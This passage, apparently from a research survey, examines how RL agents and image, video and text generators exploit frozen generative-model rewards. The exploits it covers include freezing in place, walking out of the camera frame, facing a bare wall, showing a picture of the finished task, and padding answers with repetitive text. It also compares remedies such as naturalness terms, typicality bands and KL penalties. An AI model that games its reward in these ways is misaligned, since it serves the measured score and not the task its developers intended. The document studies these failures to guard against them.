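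Defences reported as robust have often failed once attackers adapted to them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two simple ways of cleaning an image, JPEG compression and added noise. Both kept accuracy at about 40% against an attacker who didn't know the defence. Against one who did, accuracy fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise. The paper adds that such adaptive attacks have also lowered the robustness reported for *diffusion purification*, in which a diffusion model cleans an image before a separate classifier sees it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also reports this weakness in purification and attributes it to the method's reliance on randomness.

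These adaptive attacks targeted purification and low-compute filters, not diffusion models used as classifiers, so they don't refute the results for Stable Diffusion. But they are a reason for caution about one of TADPoLe's apparent safeguards, the fresh noise it draws at every step. An attacker can average over many noise draws, and a reinforcement learner does so anyway because it maximises the average reward over millions of steps.

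All of these attacks change individual pixels, which an agent in a simulator can't do. A classifier could resist them and still give a high reward to a close-up of leaves, or be fooled by them and still be safe with a humanoid that can't produce the harmful pattern.

### Exploits on record and exploits that remain plausible

Image generators trained by reinforcement learning do control the whole picture, and the evidence that they exploit their rewards is strong. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with a human-preference score built on CLIP, with two rewards for matching the prompt, and with a combination. Training on the preference score led to oversaturated colours and vivid backgrounds, even with an added reward for detecting the right objects. Distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared under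 every reward. On 202 pairs of flawed and clean images, the preference score rated the clean image higher in only 108.

| What raised the score | What the learner controlled | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt printed as text (Rodriguez and colleagues) | SVG code, rendered by a program | CLIP and similar scores |
| Words made of pen strokes (*CLIPDraw*) | strokes, adjusted with gradients | CLIP |
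| A squirrel painted on a flat surface (Poole and colleagues) | a 3D scene, adjusted with gradients | frozen diffusion model |
| A misspelt number above the wrong number of turtles (*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*) | the whole image | LLaVA |
| Oversaturated colours (Hong and colleagues) | the whole image | preference score built on CLIP |

Only the painted squirrel example uses a frozen generative model as the reward, and none of the learners controls a body subject to physics. An agent that does could plausibly raise its score with a leafy close-up, a well-drawn room or a prompt spelled out in toy blocks, but only if the scene makes it possible.

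The painted squirrel suggests a related trick that a preference for shape wouldn't prevent. A robot in a room with a poster or a screen could hold up a picture of the finished task. The picture would have the right shapes as well as the right textures, and if it were close enough to the camera, the rendering could look just like one of the task actually finished.

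## Which images an unconditional naturalness term favours

A humanoid tied in a knot would make a strange photograph, and so would a prompt spelled out in toy blocks. An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for ordinary-looking pictures as well as for pictures that fit the prompt:

$$r(x) = \log p(y\mid x) + \lambda \log p(x)$$

The first part is the implicit classifier. The second is the *unconditional naturalness term*, the log-likelihood of the rendering without any prompt, and $\lambda$ is its weight. At $\lambda=0$ only the implicit classifier remains. TADPoLe's reconstruction term estimates this classifier, because its minus sign cancels the naturalness. At $\lambda=1$ the reward equals $\log p(x\mid y) + \log p(y)$, by the same form of Bayes' rule used to derive the reconstruction term.

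Since $p(y)$ is the same for every picture, the agent then earns the most reward for the picture with the highest likelihood given the caption. This is only a good idea if pictures with a high $\log p(x)$ also look natural to people, and often they don't.

### Pixels, frames or joints

The simplest version of the term uses one rendering and a diffusion model. The program adds noise $e$ to the rendering, the model makes an unconditional prediction $u$ of that noise, and the agent's reward is $-\|u-e\|^2$. The sum of this reward over all noise levels, with the right weights, estimates $\log p(x)$ up to an additive constant, as the derivation of the reconstruction term showed. No published work appears to have trained an agent on this term with an unadapted image generator.

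A second version scores frames in sequence. VIPER, the system of Escontrela and colleagues, splits the likelihood of a video into one factor per frame:

$$\log p(x_{1:T}) = \log p(x_1) + \log p(x_2\mid x_1) + \log p(x_3\mid x_1, x_2) + \dots$$

Each term in the sum becomes the reward for one step, so the score can depend on movement. To reduce computation, VIPER uses only a limited number of earlier frames and first compresses each 64-by-64-pixel frame to an 8-by-8 or 16-by-16 grid of codes. This compression can remove important details. Escontrela and colleagues report that small grids failed to capture the ball in the Atari game Breakout.

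Other methods score the body's movement directly, without a camera. *AMP* (Adversarial Motion Priors; Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) starts from a collection of motion clips, recorded from actors or drawn by animators. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the clips from the simulated character's movements, using the state of the body at two successive moments. The character receives a style reward for movements that the discriminator can't distinguish from the clips, and a separate task reward for, say, making progress along an obstacle course. The style reward is a naturalness term because it doesn't depend on the task.

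AMP's discriminator keeps learning while the character trains, so it isn't frozen. In theory, this helps prevent the character from repeating one movement too often, because an ideal discriminator's output depends on how common a movement is in the clips relative to how often the character makes it. If the character stands still most of the time, the discriminator learns to associate standing still with the character rather than the clips, and the reward falls. A frozen model would keep giving the same reward for standing still, however often the character did it.

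Newer motion priors do freeze the model. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) builds on the Score-Matching Motion Prior (SMP), which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2025. SMP uses a diffusion model trained on reference motions instead of pictures. Its program adds noise to the policy's motion at three fixed noise steps and measures the error $e_k$ of the unconditional noise prediction at each. The reward is

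$$r_{\text{SMP}}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\kappa}{3}\sum_{k\in\{22,15,8\}} \frac{e_k(x)}{\mu_k}\right)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the running mean of the error at that step and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the reward drops. Dividing by $\mu_k$ keeps the noise step with the largest errors from dominating. The 2026 paper keeps this network frozen and adds a small trainable part that adjusts it to the character's situation, on the reasoning that some reference motions are more relevant than others at a given moment.

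*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) also learns from an expert's body movements. It fits an energy function at several noise levels. This function is a network whose output tracks how probable a movement is. The agent starts training with one noise level and moves to the next once its average return is high enough, so that the reward always gives a clear signal near the agent's current behaviour.

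If a reward term is computed from an agent's joints, the agent can't hide its pose by manipulating the camera's view. But the term doesn't capture whether a drawer is open unless the drawer's state is added to its input. It also needs motion data for that type of body, which is easier to find for humans than for other creatures.

### Blank images, cartoons and blur

The best evidence about which images are most probable under a diffusion model comes from image generation. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a two-stage sampler to find these images.

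1. An ordinary sampler starts from pure noise and removes noise gradually, down to a chosen threshold.
2. From there the new sampler continues to zero noise without the small random kicks that a standard stochastic sampler adds along the way.

If the data followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the second stage would end at essentially the most probable clean picture given the half-noisy one. Real pictures aren't Gaussian, so the method is an approximation, but it works well. Karczewski and colleagues tested it on a model of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. At each of several thresholds, they compared the method's output with 512 ordinary samples and found none that was more probable.

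The table gives the average negative log-likelihood in bits per colour value, so a lower number means a more probable picture. Values can be negative because they are computed from probability densities, which can exceed 1.

| Model trained on | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.17 to 4.44 | 0.24 to 2.65 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels wide | 3.16 | −2.74 to −2.10 |
| Churches, 256 pixels wide | 0.77 | −1.15 to −0.66 |
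| Faces, 256 pixels wide | 1.01 | −4.01 to −2.58 |

Images that are more probable under the model look worse. The sampler produces blank images at a high noise threshold, cartoon-like drawings at a moderate one, and blurry photographs at a low one. The training data contained no cartoons.

A face image has 196,608 colour values, so a difference of 5 bits per value adds up to almost a million bits over the whole picture. Raising the probability of a prompt from one in a million to near certainty is worth only 20 bits. At $\lambda=1$, a reward with this range would hardly depend on the prompt. The actual range would be smaller, because the pictures an agent can produce differ much less than a sharp face and a smear do.

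Karczewski and colleagues blurred real face photographs from the test set by different amounts. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and more blur raised it further. They also compared likelihood with PNG file size, which is smaller for simpler pictures, and found a 97% correlation between high likelihood and small file size over 1,344 images.

The correlation could be much weaker among sharp photographs alone. The 1,344 images are 192 samples at each of seven blur strengths, one of which is zero, so six sevenths of them are deliberately blurred. Blur both shrinks the file and raises the likelihood, which accounts for much of the correlation. The experiment alone doesn't show that a sharp photograph of a plain wall has a higher likelihood than a sharp photograph of a bookshelf, although Karczewski and colleagues' explanation suggests it should.

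They explain the result through *local intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of ways a picture could vary slightly and still be plausible. In a photograph of a lawn, any of the thousands of blades could be bent a little differently. The model has to spread its probability over all these lawns, so each exact picture receives a tiny share. A blank green rectangle has few plausible variations, so the probability around it is concentrated.

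Karczewski and colleagues found the same effect in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model TADPoLe uses, which works on compressed pictures rather than directly on pixels. They started every prompt with "A photo of" to encourage realism, but the high-density samples were still cartoon-like or blurry. This was a comparison by eye, without likelihood figures for Stable Diffusion, but it matters for $\lambda=1$ because a caption evidently doesn't stop the most probable pictures from being simplified ones.

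### The most probable image isn't a typical one

All of this can happen even if the models work correctly. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a weighted coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips one expects about 600 heads, yet the single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads in a row, which nobody will ever see. That sequence is $1.5^{400}$, or about $10^{70}$, times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But so many sequences have about 600 heads (around $10^{290}$ have exactly 600) that one of them practically always turns up instead.

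A *typical image* corresponds to a coin-flip sequence with about 600 heads. Its likelihood is close to that of real samples and well below the maximum. Every photograph contains thousands of small details that could easily have been different, so an image in which every detail takes its most probable value is as unusual as a sequence with no tails. Escontrela and colleagues mention that under a model of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the most probable image is often plain background, though no such image occurs in the data.

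An ordinary sampler draws typical images because there are so many more of them. Reinforcement learning with $\log p(x)$ as the reward instead pushes towards the images with the highest probability density, even if they are atypical. Similarly, the most likely sequence of a thousand flips of a coin slightly biased towards heads is all heads, although a typical sequence contains many tails.

Older evidence also suggests that likelihood is a poor test of whether an image belongs to the training data. Karczewski and colleagues cite several studies from 2018 to 2020, by Choi, Nalisnick, Kirichenko and their co-authors, in which generative models gave higher likelihoods to other data than to their own training data. They also cite a more recent case in which inserting a grey patch into an image raised its likelihood. These studies cover various kinds of generative model, and their details may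 not carry over to a current diffusion model, although the grey patch result closely fits the blur results.

Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, wanted to generate rare images and first considered using low likelihood under the diffusion model to identify them. They found that the model's likelihood estimates agreed neither with several common measures of rarity nor with human judgement, so they measured density in an image classifier's feature space instead, fitting a Gaussian to each class.

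An image can be probable under a density over one space and improbable under a density over another, so "natural according to the model" has a fixed meaning only when the space is specified. In pixel space, a blurred dog is highly probable, whereas in a classifier's feature space, a probable dog is one that resembles most other dogs in the collection, which is closer to what people mean by natural.

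### What an agent could gain from this

This part is inference from the image results, except for the cases of stillness that Escontrela and colleagues report. Although an agent can't blur its rendering, it can often simplify the picture.

In TADPoLe's scene of grass and sky, the humanoid is probably the hardest part of the image to predict. Suppose the unconditional denoising error averages 0.10 in cells that show only background, 0.30 in cells that show a normal body, and 0.35 in cells that show a contorted one.

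| What the camera sees | Share of frame | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Person standing normally | 10% | 0.120 |
| Body curled up in a normal way | 4% | 0.108 |
| Body curled up and contorted | 4% | 0.110 |
| Nobody | 0% | 0.100 |

With these invented numbers, the naturalness term correctly scores the normal curled-up body above the contorted one. But the contorted ball also scores higher than the person standing normally, because it takes up less of the frame, and an empty lawn scores highest of all. A humanoid filmed by a fixed camera could get the empty lawn's score by walking out of the frame. If the camera follows it, the humanoid could make itself smaller in the frame by tucking in its limbs, or by lying with its feet towards the lens so that they hide the rest of its body.

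A robot with a camera on its head can easily raise its naturalness reward by facing a bare wall. It would earn less per frame while looking at the cluttered kitchen table where it has to work.

With a video model, the easiest simplification is for the agent to stop moving, because the best guess for the next frame is then a copy of the last one. Escontrela and colleagues observed this when they trained VIPER agents on six robot-arm tasks from RLBench. At the full frame rate, the video model gave high likelihoods to motionless arms, and the resulting policies rarely moved or touched anything. The researchers suspect that the demonstrations partly caused this, because the arm accelerates slowly at first and consecutive frames are nearly identical. They addressed the problem by giving the model only every fourth frame, so that a moving arm looked different from a resting one.

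This is the closest recorded case to a naturalness term causing a failure, although the frozen generative reward was trained on expert videos of the tasks. It may not be an exploit, because Escontrela and colleagues don't say whether a motionless episode scored higher in total than an expert one. If it scored lower, this was an exploration failure.

A second case of stillness in the same paper came from replacing the video generator with BYOL, a network that predicts an encoding of the next frames instead of the frames themselves. The closer the prediction, the higher the reward. Agents often settled into a stationary pose that scored well. Escontrela and colleagues add that a likelihood computed from each frame alone would lead to stationary behaviour on many tasks, for much the same reason that a per-frame prompt reward can favour a frozen dog.

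Leaving out the camera doesn't remove the incentive to stand still. A frozen motion prior will probably give standing a high score if the reference motions include a lot of it, but may not if they contain only running and jumping.

### Why the image results may carry over only partly

Karczewski and colleagues' sampler could change every pixel, and a simulator with a sharp camera cannot produce most of what it found, the smeared faces and flat drawings. For an agent in a simulator, only the general preference for simpler images carries over, and its strength depends on how much the renderings the agent can reach differ in complexity. They may not differ much when a camera follows a humanoid across a uniform lawn.

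The likelihood results concern the full $\log p(x)$, which combines all noise levels, whereas a naturalness term built like TADPoLe's would use only levels 400 to 500 out of 1,000. The network can detect fine grain mainly at low noise, so much of a blurred photograph's advantage probably comes from levels that such a term never samples. An absent body changes a large area of the picture and should still affect the term at level 450. A term limited to this band could therefore rank two poses differently from the full likelihood, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

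Simulated pictures also don't look real, but this doesn't necessarily ruin a naturalness score. If plastic skin and painted grass lower every rendering's log-likelihood by 500 units, the differences between poses stay the same, and only those differences affect what the agent learns. The simulated look might even raise the score, since Karczewski and colleagues found cartoon-like pictures to be more probable than ordinary ones.

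The penalty cancels only if it is the same for every state, and the penalty for plastic skin disappears once the body has left the frame. Escontrela and colleagues found a clearer case in the Atari game Pong. In their expert videos, the opponent's score always stayed at zero. Agents tended to play more erratically as soon as the opponent scored a point, because the scoreboard then showed a digit the model had never seen there. The change is trivial to a person, but it disturbed the reward for the rest of the game. Masking the scoreboard when training the video model made the learned policies generally more stable.

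### How VIPER counters predictability

VIPER's video models learned from experts. For the simulated bodies of the DeepMind Control Suite, Escontrela and colleagues trained agents on the true task reward and kept the best 50 of 1,000 episodes for each task. For Atari they kept the best 100, and for RLBench a motion planner with full knowledge of the scene supplied 100 demonstrations per task. A model trained on running assigns high probability to images of running, so its likelihood already contains information about the task that a general image generator's likelihood lacks.

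Even so, Escontrela and colleagues didn't want to maximise likelihood alone, because of the coin problem. Their aim was for the agent's videos to be distributed like the experts', which means making the divergence between two distributions small. Write $q$ for the distribution of the agent's videos and $p$ for the model's:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = \mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(x_{1:T})] - H[q(x_{1:T})]$$

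The first part is small when the agent's videos are probable, and the entropy $H[q]$ is large when they are varied. Suppose an agent can choose how often the weighted coin from the earlier example shows heads.

| Agent shows heads | Mean log-likelihood per flip | Entropy per flip | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| 60% of the time | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

Always showing heads scores best on likelihood alone. With the entropy added, the best strategy is to show heads as often as the coin does, which gives the maximum possible sum of 0. This solves the typicality problem, as long as one can compute the entropy.

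For videos one can't, at least not directly, and VIPER uses an exploration bonus in its place:

$$r_t = \log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}}$$

In one version, several small networks each predict what will happen next, and the bonus is large where they disagree, which tends to be where the agent has little experience. In tests on the DeepMind Control Suite, the agent's behaviour collapsed without the bonus ($\beta=0$) and improved as the bonus's weight increased. Equal weighting worked well. With the bonus, VIPER nearly matched its experts on these tasks without using any task reward.

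The bonus rewards what is new to the agent, rather than entropy itself, and it shrinks as the networks learn. A policy could in principle explore for a while and then settle in a predictable state once the rest of the world has become familiar. Escontrela and colleagues don't report this, but they list a related limitation: when the environment or the demonstrator behaves randomly, the agent may prefer states in which the model is less uncertain, even if they are worse for the task. For example, a robot in a windy garden might get the most reward by looking away from the moving leaves.

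### Diffusion Reward and conditional entropy

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, also trained their video model on experts, with 20 videos for each of seven Meta-World tasks and 50 for each of three tasks with a robot hand. They changed what the reward measures. VIPER asks how probable the agent's actual next frame is. Diffusion Reward uses only the last two frames, lets the model generate the next one, and pays the agent more when the model's predictions are concentrated on few possibilities:

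$$r^{\text{ce}} = -H\big(p(\cdot\mid \text{last two frames})\big)$$

The idea is that the model's predictions of what comes next vary little after expert behaviour and widely after unfamiliar behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested this on videos with different shares of random actions. By one measure of visual difference, the model's generated frames differed from one another by an average of 0.017 after expert footage, 0.037 when a quarter of the actions were random, and 0.060 when all were. The difference doesn't always increase with the share of random actions, since three quarters random gave 0.065, and the values vary widely within each group.

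Diffusion Reward addresses a different fault of likelihood than its bias toward simple images. VIPER's reward dropped sharply on expert videos of tasks absent from its training data, although the behaviour in them was just as good. The entropy reward stayed near its best value on such videos. In agent training, Diffusion Reward beat the best competing method by 38% on the Meta-World tasks and 35% on the robot-hand tasks. All the methods compared, including VIPER, also received the plain success signal.

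Predictable scenes remain attractive under this formula, perhaps more than before. Offered a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides, an agent that wants low entropy picks the second. What keeps Diffusion Reward's agents moving is the rest of the reward:

$$r = 0.05\,\bar r^{\text{ce}} + 0.95\, r^{\text{novelty}} + r^{\text{success}}$$

Here $\bar r^{\text{ce}}$ is the entropy reward rescaled by its mean and spread on the expert videos, and $r^{\text{novelty}}$ is an exploration bonus. The weights aren't shares of the total reward, because the two terms may differ in size. Huang and colleagues tested different weightings on two robot-hand tasks, opening a door and hammering. Success fell substantially when the entropy reward had nearly all the weight, and they suggest that the agent gets stuck in local optima. Success also fell when novelty had nearly all the weight.

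Too much novelty can also be harmful. Huang and colleagues set the novelty weight to zero for a task in which the hand must turn a pen, because a high bonus could lead the hand to drop it.

The rescaling helps because raw log-likelihoods differ widely in size from task to task, a problem that any naturalness term will share. Huang and colleagues believe this is why the original VIPER did worse than a pure novelty reward in their experiments, since the likelihood could outweigh the exploration bonus. A rescaled version of VIPER did better, but not as well as their own method.

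The comparison of random and expert actions doesn't include a motionless robot. This may not matter much for a model trained on expert videos, because an arm hanging idle in mid-task is unlike anything in those videos and could make the model's predictions uncertain. But internet video contains many scenes in which nothing happens, so a generator trained on it has little uncertainty about what follows two identical frames of an empty lawn.

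## Whether a naturalness term removes exploits or moves them

When a researcher adds $\lambda \log p(x)$ to a prompt reward, the agent keeps its contorted poses if the weight $\lambda$ is very small and looks for the simplest picture it can produce if $\lambda$ is very large. Sometimes no weight in between gives a good compromise.

### Three states and one weight

Suppose the prompt is "a person walking", the camera is fixed, and the agent can reach three states. In state A, the humanoid takes an ordinary stride. In state B, it contorts itself so that its legs fill much of the picture. In state C, it has walked half out of the frame, so the picture is mostly plain lawn and sky.

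Each state has two scores, whose values are invented. The prompt score, $s = \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y)$, can be positive and is what TADPoLe's reconstruction term estimates. The naturalness score is $n = \log p(x)$. The agent's reward is $s + \lambda n$.

| State | Prompt score | Naturalness | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary stride | 5 | −100 | 5 | −5 | −15 | −45 |
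| B, contorted | 8 | −110 | 8 | −3 | −14 | −47 |
| C, half hidden | 4 | −80 | 4 | −4 | −12 | −36 |

B wins at every weight below 0.133 and C at every weight above it. A never wins, and at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 it comes last.

The weight acts as a price for naturalness, in units of prompt score. Compared with A, state B gains 3 units of prompt score and gives up 10 of naturalness, so A beats B only if $\lambda$ is above 0.3. State C gives up 1 unit of prompt score and gains 20 of naturalness, so A beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.05. In general, A wins for weights in the interval

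$$\frac{s_B-s_A}{n_A-n_B} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{s_A-s_C}{n_C-n_A}$$

and here the lower limit is larger than the upper one. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 gets rid of the contortion, but the agent then walks half out of the frame.

The result depends heavily on C's naturalness score. If that score were −97 instead of −80, the upper limit would be 0.333, and A would win for weights between 0.30 and 0.33. To choose a weight in that interval on purpose, the researcher would have to know both exploits' scores before the agent had found them.

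### The hull condition

The same result can be shown geometrically for any number of states. Each reachable state is a point, with its prompt score on the horizontal axis and its naturalness on the vertical axis. For a given weight, states with equal reward lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right. The state with the highest reward is the last point this line touches as it moves up and to the right at a fixed slope. Changing the weight changes only the slope.

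The line can stop only at a point on the upper right boundary of the *convex hull*, the shape an elastic band would take if stretched around all the points. So a weight can select the intended state only if that state lies on this boundary, which means that no weighted average of other reachable states is at least as high on both scores and higher on one. This is a standard property of weighted sums, but no published work appears to have applied it to a generative reward for agents.

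In the example, a policy that spends a quarter of its time in B and three quarters in C has an average prompt score of 5, the same as A's, and an average naturalness of −87.5, which is 12.5 units higher than A's. If C's naturalness were −97, the same policy would average −100.25, a quarter of a unit lower than A.

New states can push A off the boundary but can never put it back. A weight may therefore appear to work only because the agent explores badly and hasn't found C. The same reward could fail with a better learning algorithm.

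### Admitting only typical images

The weighted term goes wrong partly because it keeps rewarding extra naturalness even after a picture looks ordinary. An alternative is to accept any naturalness score within a set range, without rewarding higher scores inside it. If typical renderings score between −105 and −95, this range includes A but excludes B, which is too improbable, and C, which is too simple.

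A hard band pays the prompt score inside the range and nothing outside, which gives an agent far outside it no hint of which way to go. A softer version subtracts a penalty in proportion to the distance from the band:

$$r = s - \kappa\, d(n)$$

Here $d(n)$ is 0 inside the band, 5 for B and 15 for C. A beats C for any positive $\kappa$ and beats B for any $\kappa$ above 0.6, so the researcher no longer has to choose a value from a narrow interval. The hull condition doesn't apply because this reward isn't a weighted sum of the two scores.

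This example needs only the lower edge of the band. C matches the prompt less well than A, and it won earlier only because the reward counted its extra 20 units of naturalness. The upper edge would matter if a very simple picture also scored above 5 on the prompt.

The band has to apply to each state separately. If it applied to the average over an episode, the agent could spend two thirds of its time in B and one third in C. It would then average exactly −100 in naturalness and 6.67 in prompt score, well above A's prompt score.

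Noise is also a problem, because TADPoLe draws noise once per step and a naturalness estimate built the same way would fluctuate. Suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 units and the program uses a hard band. A then falls inside the band on 38% of steps and B on 24%. The average rewards are 1.91 for A and 1.93 for B, so the contortion, B, again gets the higher reward. Averaging the estimate over 25 draws puts A inside on 99% of steps and B on fewer than 1%, but requires 25 times as many noise predictions.

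It is also unclear where to put the band. Likelihoods of photographs are a poor guide because simulated skin and grass may shift every score. The researcher would need renderings of the same body behaving normally, but a band fitted to standing and walking could exclude rarer poses that a prompt asks for, such as the splits or a handstand. The weighted term has the same bias against rare behaviour.

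Neither version can deal with a failure that looks natural. Suppose state D, which scores 6 and −101, is a person standing convincingly when the prompt asks for walking. D lies inside the band and beats A. It also beats A in the weighted sum at every weight below 1, so A no longer wins between 0.30 and 0.33, as it did when C scored −97. The fault is in the prompt score, which ranks standing above walking, much as when the noun outweighs the verb. Even a perfect measure of naturalness couldn't correct this, because standing is natural.

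### What a naturalness term can achieve

The example so far is unfavourable to the naturalness term because the contorted pose B is only slightly less natural than a proper stride. Suppose the agent can also tie itself in a knot that scores 9 on the prompt and −400 on naturalness. A beats the knot at any weight above 0.0133. At a weight of 0.02, the knot totals 1, A totals 3 and B totals 5.8. B still wins, but a slightly contorted walker may be acceptable in cases where a knot isn't.

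A small weight can therefore remove the most grotesque exploits without making simple pictures attractive. It might also help the agent search. A humanoid has many joints, and most combinations of joint angles look like nothing a person would do. If a mild penalty steers the agent away from these, it spends more of its two million steps on ordinary poses and may be more likely to find a proper stride. This benefit is plausible but hasn't been measured, and it would be lost if the term made the empty lawn attractive.

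Some support comes from image generators. Hong and colleagues, who had found distorted objects under every reward they tried, added a separate check for realism. They prompted a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a question about whether each image contained unrealistic artefacts, and used the probability of "no" as the reward. They tuned the question's wording automatically on about 200 example images.

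On a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, adding this check to the preference score raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58. The match with the prompt stayed about the same, and the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. With a larger generator, realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66. One AI model supplied the reward and another graded the results, so the two may share biases that people don't have. But the gain is large and appeared with every reward combination tested.

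The check may have worked because it uses a question about artefacts rather than a likelihood. A blurred or blank image can have a very high $p(x)$, but that question doesn't favour such an image. The experiment supports penalising what people would call unnatural, but doesn't show whether $\log p(x)$ is a good way to do so.

### The missing experiment with agents

No published ablation appears to add a true $\log p(x)$ term to an agent's text-based reward and vary its weight. TADPoLe's weight sweep doesn't test this, since neither of its terms rewards images for being probable in general. Adding the term would take little extra compute because Luo and colleagues' program already has both the unconditional noise prediction and the true noise. It could add the unconditional error to the reward without another pass through the network, though only for the middle noise levels.

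The closest experiments with agents are those of Huang and colleagues. On two robot-hand tasks, they compared log-likelihood with conditional entropy as rewards, using both a diffusion model and a transformer to predict the video. Entropy was again more useful. Performance also dropped when they removed the randomness from the diffusion model's sampling, so a noisy naturalness term may harm exploration less than one would fear. But these agents had a success signal and no prompt, so they had no text score to exploit.

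### A likelihood bonus for a language model

The most direct test of a likelihood term comes from language models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) starts from a reward that checks whether a response obeys the constraints in an instruction. Such a reward ignores whether the response is a good answer to the underlying request. The paper tries to repair this by adding a bonus for responses that a reference model finds likely:

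$$r = r_{\text{ver}} + \alpha \exp(\bar\ell)$$

Here $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the reward for obeying the constraints, and $\bar\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word), given the request without the constraints. The model gets the bonus only when $r_{\text{ver}}$ is positive.

| | Before training | After training with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood per token | −1.50 | −0.68 |
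| Response quality | 3.98 | 1.91 |
| Length in tokens | 485 | 1,677 |
| Share of two-token sequences that are unique | 0.713 | 0.177 |

The model learned to write long, repetitive answers because repetitive text is easy to predict. This could raise the average without making every sentence more probable. For example, adding 1,192 tokens of padding at −0.35 to an ordinary 485-token answer at −1.50 would have raised the average to −0.68. An agent could do something similar by moving briefly and then holding a predictable pose for the rest of the episode.

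This is good evidence that a likelihood bonus can create an exploit when the rest of the reward does not encourage repetition. It is weaker evidence about small bonus weights, since the result covers only one bonus size. A language model also chooses every token, so it can produce the textual equivalent of a blank image, while a humanoid may be unable to produce a blank image if the camera follows it.

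### Anchoring a video generator to real data

Other researchers keep a model close to real data without rewarding likelihood directly. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a text-to-video generator, Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, against a fixed reward model that had learned from pairs of videos which of the two was better. The reward model scores the compressed, partly noisy video, which saves the computation needed to decode every frame.

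Without any restraint, the reward rose to about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24, and had collapsed by step 100.

In a second run, Su and colleagues added an anchor by continuing to train the generator on real videos with its original loss. The failure developed more slowly and looked different.

| Step | Reward | Videos that move | Imaging quality | Consistency of the subject |
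|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68% | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54% | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 28% | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The benchmark labels each of 72 videos as moving or still, and the number labeled moving fell from 49 (68%) at the start to 20 (28%) at the end. The subject also looked more consistent from frame to frame, because nothing changes in a still video. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos at 0.75 on average and real ones at 0.55.

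The evidence is mixed on whether the anchor replaced a grossly unnatural exploit with a natural-looking one, as in the worked example. In another run against a fixed reward, the share of moving videos was practically unchanged after 500 steps, while imaging quality fell from 67.9 to 60.0. Two runs with a continually retrained reward model, but without the final method's anchors, also ended with fewer than 20% of videos moving, so stillness isn't unique to the anchored run. Su and colleagues also report that the anchored reward showed no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates, so the rise across the three checkpoints may partly be fluctuation.

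The anchor also differs from a naturalness term because it trains the generator to reproduce real videos, and a generator that made only blank videos would do this badly. A naturalness term scores whatever the agent produces, and a blank picture can score very well. The generator also received the reward model's gradients, which gave it an advantage over an agent in exploiting that model.

Su and colleagues also compared two training methods in a way that bears on the choice between a weight and a band. Both retrained the reward model as the generator trained. The first trained the generator towards a fixed score of 0.9, which it never reached. The second stopped pushing the score up whenever a generated video scored as high as a real video for the same prompt, which happened on 44% of the generator's steps. Before training, 68% of videos contained motion. After 100 steps, the figure was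 57% with the first method and 69% with the second. Stopping at the level of real data seems to have prevented the loss of motion, though the difference is nine videos out of 72 and each method was run only once. The cap applied to the main reward, not to a naturalness term.

### KL penalties in practice

Generators are often trained with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting distribution. Like VIPER's objective, this penalty amounts to a naturalness term plus a reward for variety.

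Tan and colleagues tested such a penalty on a generator of human motion, and it lowered quality more clearly than it raised diversity. Diversity rose from 9.465 to 9.482, slightly closer to the 9.503 of real motions, but the first figure has a stated uncertainty of 0.075. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real motions, got worse, from 0.132 to 0.172, and the motions matched the text slightly less well.

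This makes sense because the generator's distance before finetuning was 0.473, so the penalty pulled it back towards a model whose motions were less lifelike. A KL penalty preserves the old model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was natural. There was also little exploitation for the penalty to correct, since Tan and colleagues found no sign of it when five people rated the motions for each of 100 prompts.

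An agent trained from scratch has no sensible starting policy to stay close to. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites work by Laidlaw and colleagues showing that, even with such a policy, penalising changes in the agent's actions can be ineffective, and penalising changes in the states it visits may be better. For example, a small, steady change in a humanoid's steps could take it out of the camera's view.

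### When a KL penalty fails in theory

Kwa and colleagues write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error, and ask what happens when a policy maximises the average of $U$ minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a starting policy. The answer depends on how rare extreme rewards are under that starting policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

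$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,\Pr(U>t) = \infty \quad\text{for every } a>0$$

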